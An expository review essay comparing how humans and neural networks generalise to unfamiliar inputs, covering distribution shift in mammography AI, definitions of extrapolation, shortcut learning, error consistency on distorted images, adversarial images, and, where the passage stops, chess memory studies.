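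The best evidence on the claim about data would be learning curves that show how skill grows with each example, for people and networks with similar prior knowledge. The engineer Mithil Vakde provides some of the evidence for networks in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. He trained a small network from random weights on about a thousand ARC puzzles in an hour and a half, and it solved 44% of the test puzzles. Networks therefore don't always need vast amounts of data, though Vakde considers the test still unsolved for systems that learn from so little.

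### How much accuracy people lose after a shift

The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that networks become unreliable outside the space of their training examples, however many examples they have. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a network with 2 billion weights that still made mistakes in multiplication after its developers had trained it on 50 million records of arithmetic. He wrote that 70% accuracy would be excellent for free throws in basketball but is terrible for multiplication, where 47,323 times 19,223 is always 909,690,029 and a near miss is wrong. He concluded that the network had not understood multiplication.

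Marcus's example illustrates the difference between learning a rule, as people do for long multiplication, and learning many of its results. It is weak evidence about performance in unfamiliar conditions, because the network had been trained extensively on multiplication. The network was also a small model from 2023, which makes it a poor guide to the models of 2026.

In a September 2025 review article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Ilievski and colleagues extend this criticism to statistical systems in general, but they report no new experiment. They credit statistical systems with strengths such as handling complex data and processing large amounts of it efficiently. They also find that people overgeneralise by stereotyping, and language models by making up facts.

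To test the claim about shift, researchers would need to give people and networks the same altered cases, compare their accuracy before and after the change, and decide what counts as a smaller decline. Suppose a person falls from 90% to 80% and a network from 98% to 85%. The network has lost more points, 13 against 10, and its errors have multiplied by seven and a half while the person's have only doubled. But the network is still more accurate. A hospital choosing between them for the altered cases should choose the network, though a psychologist could reasonably conclude that the person generalises better.

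The altered cases must also be new to the network, because a model that has already seen the answers will look more robust than it is. Ilievski and colleagues cite Li and Flanigan, who found that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on later ones. People can have seen a test before too, but they have usually read much less of the internet than such a model has.

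### What people might do differently

Lake, Ullman and colleagues proposed a mechanism in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016; journal version 2017). They argued that machines with human-like learning would need to build causal models of the world, not merely recognise patterns. They would also need intuitive theories of physics and psychology, meaning basic expectations about how objects move and why people act as they do. And they would need to use what they had learned about how to learn, and to combine familiar parts into new ideas.

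A causal model can help after a shift. Suppose smokers in one town often have yellow-stained fingers, and a network learns to predict lung cancer partly from the stains. In another town, dye workers have yellow fingers whether they smoke or not. The network now overestimates the risk for dye workers who don't smoke, because the stains no longer indicate smoking. A doctor who knows that smoking causes both the stains and the cancer can ask whether the patient smokes, even if she has never seen a dye worker with stained fingers before.

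A causal model helps only as far as it is correct. The typhoid physician presumably had views about what caused disease, but he didn't count his own hands among the causes. So even if people reason about causes, it doesn't follow that they are more reliable than neural networks in unfamiliar conditions, unless they usually get the causes right.

A learner can also handle new cases by combining familiar parts. Someone who knows how to hop and what "backwards" means can hop backwards on request without having seen anyone do it. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, and Lake and Marco Baroni later studied it in neural networks.

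Ilievski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating the process of generalising from its product. In their account, people tend to abstract categories and rules from examples, which they can then combine or apply to a new field by analogy. Statistical systems fit probability distributions to data, and these sometimes extend to new cases but fail on those too far from the training data. But the researchers admit that nobody understands the human mechanism well enough to copy it, so their account of the human side is partly conjecture.

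Benjamin Paaßen, one of the authors, told Nienhaus in *Humans and Machines Learn Differently* that "generalization" means completely different things for AI and for humans. Two studies can therefore both report that a learner generalises well while measuring unrelated abilities.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether people generalise in a better way, because different mechanisms can produce equal scores. Comparing which cases each learner gets wrong would be more informative, as would changing either the cause or the appearance while keeping the other fixed. For example, an experimenter could remove the stains from a smoker's fingers. A learner that relied only on the stains would lower its estimate of the smoker's risk of disease, while one that knew smoking causes the risk would not. Researchers can also look inside a network for something that works like a rule or a causal model.

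Marcus thinks a machine has now shown something of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day OpenAI released the model, Marcus (2026) called it impressive. He quoted the organisation ARC Prize, which reported that the model surpassed human performance on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels and wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar environments. In one environment, it recorded the lengths of the mechanisms and worked out which control performed which operation. Marcus had campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that build symbolic models of the world, and he found the result "extraordinarily" vindicating.

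The result supports Marcus's view of what good generalisation requires, but it may undermine his view of what networks can do. If training alone taught a network to write and use such descriptions, symbolic models no longer distinguish people from networks. If OpenAI's engineers added special machinery to do this, his criticism of plain networks still stands. Marcus says outsiders don't yet know much about how the system works, and he calls his reaction very tentative.

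Marcus still expects plenty of problems on open-ended tasks in the real world, and he calls the robustness of the new ability the key question. Researchers could test that robustness by changing an environment's rules after the model has described them and checking whether it corrects its description.

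## The case that the answer depends on how the comparison is set up

We may not be able to say whether people and networks share the same limits until someone defines the terms of the comparison. "Unfamiliar" means unlike some set of earlier cases, so anyone who says that a person copes better with unfamiliar inputs has to say which earlier cases they mean. Nobody can list all of a person's earlier cases. For this reason, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) measure unfamiliarity in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* by how hard people find each kind of image.

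What counts as familiar is also not clear-cut for neural networks. A language model usually learns from a huge amount of general text, then from a smaller set of worked examples, then from feedback on its answers. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) treats these stages as separate but interacting distributions, which researchers can often observe only in part.

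### Three pasts for one radiologist

Suppose a radiologist has spent ten years reading mammograms from one model of machine. Her hospital buys a new model whose images differ in contrast and grain. On the first day, she reads the new images almost as accurately as the old ones, while a network trained on the old machine's images does noticeably worse.

The network's half of this story is realistic. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system on mammograms from 115,973 British women. It recalled (flagged for further checks) 6.3% of the women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. Fewer than 2% of the women had cancer, even counting tumours found up to 39 months later, so most of the extra recalls were presumably false alarms. de Vries, Colosimo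 and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that recall rates roughly tripled after just a software upgrade to the equipment.

The radiologist's half of the comparison is invented. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports on a study of real radiologists, led by William Lotter, which found that the settings used to take the images affect their performance too.

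If the radiologist's past experience is taken to be her professional practice, the new images are out of distribution for both her and the network. Because she handled them better than the network did, the result supports the view that people have a better way of generalising. This definition of past experience is a natural one for studying expertise, but it can be hard to apply. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in the UK and found many different settings and software versions, so a radiologist who has worked at several hospitals may already have read images much like the new ones.

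If everything she has ever seen counts as her training, the new images are far less unfamiliar. She has recognised things in fog, at dusk and in badly printed newspapers, so she has long practice at ignoring differences in contrast and grain. In that case, the test images were mostly inside her training distribution but outside the network's, and the test is poor evidence about which of them generalises better. A fairer comparison would use a network trained on a wide range of ordinary images before any mammograms.

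A lifetime's experience may also be larger than it seems. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, considers an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes. Buckner thinks this might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples, where common sense might count one. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes, and the brain can replay them many times during sleep. One example is surely too few, but tens of thousands seems generous, because an infant would learn much less from nearly identical views of one toy than from views of thousands of different toys.

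If her past includes her ancestors' lives, the answer depends on how one describes the change. None of them ever saw an X-ray, so both machines' images are equally new by this standard, and all her work with X-rays counts as generalisation. But her ancestors had to recognise things in changing light, so natural selection may have prepared her for this kind of change in contrast. Evolution also left her no stock of remembered cases. Buckner argues that the genome probably has room only for general principles of wiring, not for specific knowledge. If so, evolution gave her an inductive bias, and the network's counterpart is the design its engineers chose.

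The answer also depends on whether the system is scored on its decisions or on how it ranks images. Kelly and colleagues also ran the system at two London screening services in 2023, with a recall threshold chosen from 2016 data. It recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Yet the chance that it would rate a breast with cancer as more suspicious than one without was 98%, the same as in the older data. The system generalised very well in its ranking but badly in its decisions, because the old threshold no longer suited the new images. The researchers then made the threshold stricter. The human readers had also presumably had years to get used to newer equipment, whereas the system was exposed to seven years of change at once.

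The answer also depends on when people are tested. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, mammogram readers spent one day learning to read a shortened kind of MRI scan. As a group, they then caught 86% of cancers and correctly cleared 86% of the scans without cancer. Readers new to breast MRI did worse than those familiar with it, but they improved during the test without being told the right answers. Scoring only their first few scans will therefore give a lower result than scoring their last few, whereas the order of scans makes no difference for a network with fixed weights.

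### A definition that makes everything extrapolation

A geometrical definition of novelty would avoid some of these choices. One can treat an image as a point with a coordinate for each number in its file, so that a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The convex hull of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is the set of all their weighted averages:

$$\mathrm{Hull}(X) = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1 \Big\}$$

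The convex hull of a set of points on a line is the stretch from the lowest to the highest. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call it interpolation when a new point lies in the hull of the training data and extrapolation when it lies outside. This definition fits the sine-curve experiment of Hasson and colleagues, where the hull ran from −5 to 5.

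In many dimensions, however, almost every new point lies outside the hull. Suppose each case consists of independent measurements and there are 1,000 training cases. A new case can lie in the hull only if each of its measurements falls between the smallest and largest training values. A single new measurement is equally likely to take any of 1,001 places in the ranking, and only the two end places are outside this range, so the chance of falling within it is 999/1,001, or 99.8%. The chance that every measurement falls within its range is still 98% for ten measurements, but only about 0.25% for 3,000. Even then, the case may lie outside the hull, in a corner of the ranges that contains no training cases.

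More data helps very little. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of $N$ others approaches zero whenever

$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

As a rough guide, a sample needs at least 50 points in 20 dimensions and at least ten trillion in 100. Every two extra dimensions nearly double the number needed.

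The same thing happens with real photographs, even though they don't fill a ball evenly. Balestriero and colleagues passed images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, through a trained network that describes each image with 512 numbers. When they used 10 of these numbers, 90% of the test images lay in the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Networks that label such images correctly are therefore nearly always extrapolating in this sense, and the claim that they can only interpolate is false. But people would also be extrapolating almost every time they looked at something, so this definition cannot distinguish people from networks.

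Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the hull is the wrong test of novelty. If one photograph shows a cup facing forward and another shows it turned by 20 degrees, a photograph of it turned by 10 degrees is plainly in between. Yet this photograph is not a weighted average of the other two, which would look like a double exposure. It therefore lies outside their hull, even though only the angle has changed and the new angle is well within the range.

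Bonnasse-Gahot looked for simpler descriptions of this kind inside small networks that recognised handwritten digits or everyday objects. A second network compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last internal layer. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve accuracy, and most test images did lie in the hull when described this way. With sixteen numbers, only about half did. Whether an image lay in the hull did not reliably predict whether the network would classify it correctly, and its distance from the nearest training image was a better predictor.

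Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can make points outside a hull appear to lie inside it. This warning applies less to Bonnasse-Gahot's version because it kept the information that the networks needed for their answers. Both papers reject the hull as a predictor of errors, and Balestriero and colleagues call for a better definition.

The distance between cases is more useful, but it depends on how the cases are described. Two scans from different machines may differ greatly pixel by pixel but look very similar to a radiologist who attends to the shape of a lump. Researchers can read the numbers a network uses internally to describe each scan, but they have no such numbers for the radiologist.

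### What a learner knows and what it does

Even if everyone agreed on which cases were unfamiliar, a wrong answer might not indicate a lack of knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They know something about gravity but lack the hand control to show it.

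Firestone gives three ways to make a comparison fair, each with an example from image recognition:

1. Limit machines like humans. Tiny changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it though people notice nothing. When researchers designed changes that had to work through a model of the human retina, the altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least at a brief glance.
2. Limit humans like machines. Some networks label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list. People who also had to choose from a few labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
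3. Fit the task to each side. People recognise small patches of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but those tests used patches selected for people. With patches selected for networks, their accuracy collapsed as well.

Agreement above chance is a weak standard, so the label example shows only that part of the difference came from the format. People may also excuse every failure as mere performance. Firestone's examples avoid this because the researchers named a specific constraint, changed it and tested again.

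Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. Researchers have compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers through Plexiglas, then credited the difference in performance to the children's minds. Critics of AI do something similar, he argues, when they complain that networks exploit flaws in a scoring system. People exploit such flaws too. Players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling statues because each one earned a few points.

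The charge fits some arguments for human superiority, such as Sutskever's example of the 100-hour student. But Buckner is rebutting particular criticisms. He explicitly leaves open whether networks can transfer what they learn to radically different tasks, combine ideas in new ways or learn causes, which are the abilities Lake, Marcus and others care most about.

### Controls for a fair test

A fair test of people and networks on unfamiliar cases needs at least four controls:

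- Equal time. Both sides should be free to think or both should work under a limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how much time human participants had, and gives full credit only if they also state how much a typical question took.
- Equal instructions. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, want people and models to receive the same directions and worked examples, and to have the same tools.
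- A familiar input format. A person who has to read a picture as a table of pixel values will do badly for reasons that have nothing to do with the picture.
- A human baseline on the same items, which some tests of chess programs lack. The people must also be trying. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers have to report signs of poor motivation, because a badly run baseline comes out too low and flatters the model.

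These controls can conflict. Burnell and colleagues ask for the same conditions on both sides, including the response format, while Firestone thinks it is sometimes fairer to give each side a different task. For example, psychologists who study reward give rats water and adults money, because rats don't value money. Researchers also have to choose which people to test. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which suits tests of general abilities but would be useless for a comparison on reading mammograms.

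Experimenters can deal with most of these problems, so the question is still worth asking. *CogGym* (2026) turns published psychology experiments into trials that people and models complete with the same instructions and response options. It repeats the experiments with new participants and excludes experiments whose human results prove unreliable.

Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Firestone describes a study in which nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same. Poor eyesight could not explain people's success, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and nothing about the shapes obviously favoured people. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million. The set-up seems unlikely to explain that gap, but the networks date from 2018, so the result does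 not settle what current models can do.

The radiologist's case can also be tested experimentally. Researchers could give her and the network the same scans from both machines on the first day, to compare them on professional practice. They could then repeat the test with networks first trained on ordinary photographs, to see how much of her advantage comes from broader experience. Researchers can't remove evolution's contribution from a radiologist, but they can vary a network's built-in design and find out which designs perform best on scans from the new machine.

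## Recognising distorted and unfamiliar images

Researchers can compare people with networks fairly easily using images, because they can show both the same picture, offer both the same labels, and distort the picture in small, measured steps. If people and networks share one limit on generalisation, they should lose accuracy at about the same amount of distortion and get the same pictures wrong. Participants need no professional training, but any adult has had decades of practice at recognising dogs and chairs.

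### Networks that coped with one distortion at a time

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested people and three well-known networks on twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, low contrast, rotation and random noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern. The pattern was meant to limit further processing in the brain, because the networks made only a single pass over each picture. People then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair.

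The networks were as accurate as people only on changes of colour. People were more accurate on the other ten distortions, slightly for low contrast and by a wide margin for blur, rotation and noise. People and networks also made different mistakes. Under heavy noise, one network labelled almost every picture "bottle", while people still used all 16 categories about equally.

The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures from the start. A network trained on one distortion easily beat people at that distortion, but the skill rarely carried over to others. Uniform noise makes every pixel randomly lighter or darker, and salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other. Training on more kinds of picture hardly helped. Networks trained on eight other kinds recognised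 only 11 to 14% of pictures with a kind of noise left out of their training. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

These networks had clearly not learned to ignore distortion in general, which people seem to do easily. In the paper's example, someone who has never been in a shower of confetti can still recognise things at a carnival parade. But like the radiologist with a new machine, that person has had years of practice with imperfect views, so the experiment does not show how much of the human advantage came from practice. Geirhos and colleagues accept that evolution and experience have exposed people to some distortions, though surely not to many of the exact ones in the tests.

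### Shortcuts in the training data

Many failures of this sort may share a cause, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data, and on new data from the same source, but fails when conditions change. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned their positions.

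People would normally go by shape, but the network used a shortcut. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the difference comes from inductive bias, which engineers can change. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have used this shortcut.

Other shortcuts are harder to foresee. Networks that had mostly seen cows on grass failed to recognise one on a beach. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did badly at new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. Standard networks also depended heavily on surface texture, and labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. When shape and texture conflict, people go by shape about 96% of the time.

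Animals and people also take shortcuts. Rats once found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. They appeared to be using the colours, which surprised researchers because rats have very poor colour vision. A student who memorises a chapter may outscore one who understands it if the exam asks only for facts. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but they lose much less accuracy than networks when those surroundings are missing.

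This gives the shared-limits view some support, since brains and networks can both learn a rule that works only under the conditions of training. But they often learn different rules, which makes them fail on different cases.

### Measuring whether two observers make the same mistakes

Since accuracy cannot reveal such a difference, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, written $c_{\text{obs}}$. Two observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ whose errors were unrelated would still agree in this sense on a share of pictures equal to

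$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two observers each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, which makes 68% agreement. If they actually agree on 84%, then

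$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

In this case, 12 of each observer's 20 mistakes fall on the same pictures, compared with the 4 expected by chance. $\kappa$ would be 1 if all 20 did and −0.25 if none did.

The measure corrects for chance but still depends partly on accuracy. In one experiment with silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and networks 54%. A person and a network with those accuracies could not score above about 0.56 on the measure, even if the network failed on every picture that the person did. When one observer is much more accurate than the other, a low score may therefore partly reflect that gap.

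Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks. The error consistency between people and networks was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and the networks agreed with one another even more. The researchers concluded that people and networks probably used very different strategies. Similar errors would be weaker evidence of a shared strategy, since two observers can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

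### Larger models and newer distortions

By 2021, the gap in accuracy between people and the best models had mostly closed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, using 85,120 human answers. The best models were more accurate than people on most sets. The largest improvement came from training on more pictures, up to 940 million instead of about one million. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time.

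The gap in errors remained. Three of the models show how loosely the two measures were connected:

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43% | 0.165 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |

Noisy Student was almost twice as accurate as AlexNet, a 2012 network, but its mistakes were hardly more like people's. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text from the web, had the highest error consistency with people of all the networks. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error consistency of about 0.39 between two people.

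These averages combine two different patterns. On twelve of the 17 sets, including those with noise and rotation, more accurate models did not make more human-like mistakes. On the other five, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. People were still more accurate than the models on those five, so part of the relationship may be arithmetical, because a model can agree with people more as its accuracy approaches theirs. But some models agreed with people on sketches almost as much as people agreed with each other, and a few agreed with people more than with other networks.

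A comparison in the same paper gives reason for caution about treating different errors as proof of different mechanisms. On pictures reduced to their edges, two networks of different designs trained on the same photographs had an error consistency of 0.68. Two networks of the same design scored only 0.10 when one of them had trained on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks. The first pair also scored higher on most other image sets, though the two pairs were nearly equal on silhouettes. If changing the training pictures can have this much effect on two networks of one design, people and networks might differ largely because they have seen different things.

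The models' success in the 2021 results may partly reflect familiarity with the distortions. Many pictures on the web are blurred, faded or badly compressed, so the training data of a model trained on hundreds of millions of them includes many of the standard distortions. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One replaces the picture with small tiles, each a different photograph of a similar colour. Others cut the picture into bent vertical lines, cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. By a standard measure of distance between collections of images, the new pictures were about 70 from a large web collection, compared with about 40 for the older test pictures.

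Nineteen people and 58 vision models took the test, and the people had two and a half seconds to look at each picture. On average, the best models matched or beat the best people. They were far ahead on stickers, shapes and checkerboards and about level on the other three, though people beat every model on the most severe version of the vertical lines. Because this compares only the best of each group, it shows what networks can do rather than how a typical one performs. People outperformed most of the models on the tiled pictures.

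One large model recognised 25% of the pictures with stickers. To measure how much it could improve, the researchers trained it further on pictures distorted in the same ways. It then recognised 67%, so its earlier failures were not simply due to missing information. As in the 2018 result, practice on a particular distortion helped a lot.

The models' error consistency with people ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and suspect that some use background details that people ignore. Their conclusion fits most of the models better than those near 0.4. Two people agreed with each other about that much in the 2021 experiments, although the pictures were different.

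People handled distortion better than networks did in 2018, but this was no longer true by 2025. The study also tested two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer ones may well do better. The evidence on mistakes has changed much less.

### Sorting pictures by how hard people find them

Averaging over all levels of distortion can hide where people and networks differ. A slightly blurred dog and a completely unrecognisable one test different things, and two distortions set to "level 3" may not be equally hard. This is another reason Xu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity by how hard people find the images. They reanalysed 14 of the 17 sets from the 2021 experiments and gave each level of each distortion an OOD score based on how far it lowered people's accuracy.

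They first convert each participant's accuracy $a$ to $l = \ln\big(a/(1-a)\big)$, which spreads out scores close to 100%. The OOD score is then

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d} - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

where $\bar{l}_{d}$ is the average for the distorted pictures, $\bar{l}_{ud}$ the average for undistorted ones, and $s_{ud}$ the standard deviation for undistorted ones. In their data, the undistorted average was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that reduced everyone to 70% would score about −4.6, and one that reduced everyone to guessing among 16 categories would score about −17.

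The scores fell into four groups when the researchers fitted a statistical model to them:

- Reference: undistorted pictures and those with so little distortion that people hardly notice a difference in difficulty.
- Near-OOD: people lose a moderate amount of accuracy.
- Far-OOD: people lose much more, at rates that vary with the kind of distortion.
- Extreme-OOD: people are guessing.

Comparing mistakes on pictures in the extreme group is pointless, because those mistakes are guesses and cannot be used to learn how anyone sees. Earlier studies that included these pictures in their averages may have drawn unsound conclusions.

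In the near group, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong label, as if something in those pictures misled them. In the far group, mistakes depended more on the individual viewer. The difficulty of a distortion also predicted the pattern of people's mistakes better than its type did.

Xu and colleagues then compared people with 31 models from three families. Convolutional networks analyse a picture by combining small local patterns. Vision transformers divide it into patches and can relate distant patches directly. Vision-language models, such as CLIP, learn from pictures and text together. The researchers measured error consistency and misclassification agreement, which tracks whether two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label. They divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people on the same pictures.

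In the near group, vision transformers' mistakes were less human-like than those of vision-language models and convolutional networks, even though the transformers were often more accurate. In the far group, transformers matched vision-language models, and both made more human-like mistakes than convolutional networks, whose error consistency fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and detailed results agree with each other.

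Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Several models came close in their choice of wrong labels under mild distortion, but one person's mistake about a picture generally predicted another person's answer better than any model did. This is the best evidence that people's ways of recognising things have something in common that networks lack.

It does not identify what they share. The vision-language models differed from most of the others in both training data and use of text, and Xu and colleagues say it is unclear whether design or training explains the differences between families. Their score also measures difficulty, which is not quite the same as unfamiliarity. Because it is based on human accuracy, it treats heavy fog as further out of distribution than swapped colours, even though fog is more familiar, since objects are harder to recognise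 in fog.

Chang Ortega and colleagues varied a network's training goal while keeping its design and training pictures fixed. They trained it to label pictures, to capture what pictures typically look like, or to do some mixture of both. On all six tests of resemblance to human vision, including error consistency on distorted pictures, a mixture did better than either goal alone. At least some of the difference between people and networks therefore comes from what engineers train networks to do, which they can change.

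### Teaching networks what people find similar

The difference may also come from how people organise their knowledge. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out. Most vision models pick the cat, because they focus more on features like background colour and texture (Lampinen and Greff, 2025, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*). A network can be excellent at distinguishing dog breeds without representing dogs and fish as two kinds of animal.

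Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They started with 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. These were too few pictures to retrain a large model directly, so they used the answers to adjust one "teacher" model until it answered much as people do. The teacher then answered ten million new questions about a much larger collection of pictures, and the researchers trained other models on its answers.

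The effect was largest for broad categories. On questions that compared very different things, ordinary models agreed with the majority human answer 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After retraining, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time. This exceeds the 62% agreement among people, which is possible because a majority answer leaves out individual quirks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, did about as well as the better ordinary models and clearly worse than the retrained ones.

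The retrained models also generalised better. Accuracy rose on every test in which the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of a category, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. It rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. When the models learned a category from a single picture, they improved in 32 of 40 cases.

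Those who think people generalise better can take this as evidence that human concepts help under changed conditions. But the same networks could learn much of that structure from examples, without any new mechanism, so the result also fits the view that people differ from networks mainly in what they have learned. The generalisation tests measured accuracy, and a retrained model could still fail on different pictures from those people find hard.

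### Images altered to mislead networks

The most striking difference between people and networks used to be their response to adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. If these alterations had no effect on people, that would be strong evidence that people and networks rely on different features.

People are not completely immune to alterations designed to fool neural networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) designed alterations that fooled several networks at once and showed people the altered images for less than a tenth of a second. At that speed, altered cats looked like dogs, and the alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong label. Turning the same alteration upside down before adding it did much less harm, so image degradation alone did not explain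 the errors.

A brief glance might matter because it leaves people little time to correct a first impression. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations. They showed people two versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, although neither did. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly but reliably more often than chance. The same alteration could completely change a network's answer.

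In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people meaningless patterns and asked them to guess the network's answer, not to say what they saw themselves. People agreed with the network more often than chance. This shows that they could see some of what had led the network to its answer, such as a grid of squares in a pattern labelled "crossword puzzle". It doesn't show that the pattern looked like a crossword puzzle to them.

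People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to the same features, but people's choices shift only slightly where a network's answer changes completely. The overlap may be greater for some features than others. *MAME*, a study that used people's judgements to explore which image changes they can perceive, found that people and networks agreed fairly well on higher-level features but less well on low-level ones, which are closer to the raw pattern of light and dark.

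These tests also put networks at a disadvantage, because researchers build the images by searching for a network's weaknesses and have no comparable way to search a human brain. The selection of images also affected the comparison in tests with shrinking patches of photographs, although those patches were not meant to mislead. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that accuracy on patches selected for people dropped by 71 percentage points for people and by 14 for machines. On patches selected for a network, the network's accuracy dropped more than people's.

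Engineers can make networks more resistant to adversarial images by training them on such images. In 2021 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained this way relied more on shape, as people do, but handled ordinary distortions worse; turning a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

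## Chess and Go positions unlike those met in play

In chess, people and computer programs can face the same position under the same rules. Researchers can arrange the pieces as strangely as they like without changing those rules. Players have Elo ratings, which measure skill by results against other rated players. Someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. The average rating is around 1500, with a standard deviation of around 200.

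### What players remember from real and shuffled boards

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. On positions from real middle games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers shuffled the pieces, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

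Chase and Simon explained the result by chunks, familiar groups of elements that a person stores in memory as one unit, such as a castled king with the rook and pawns around it. They estimated that a master can keep only about five chunks in mind at once, but five chunks of four or five pieces each cover most of a board. Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, cite a recent estimate that an expert knows about 300,000 chunks.

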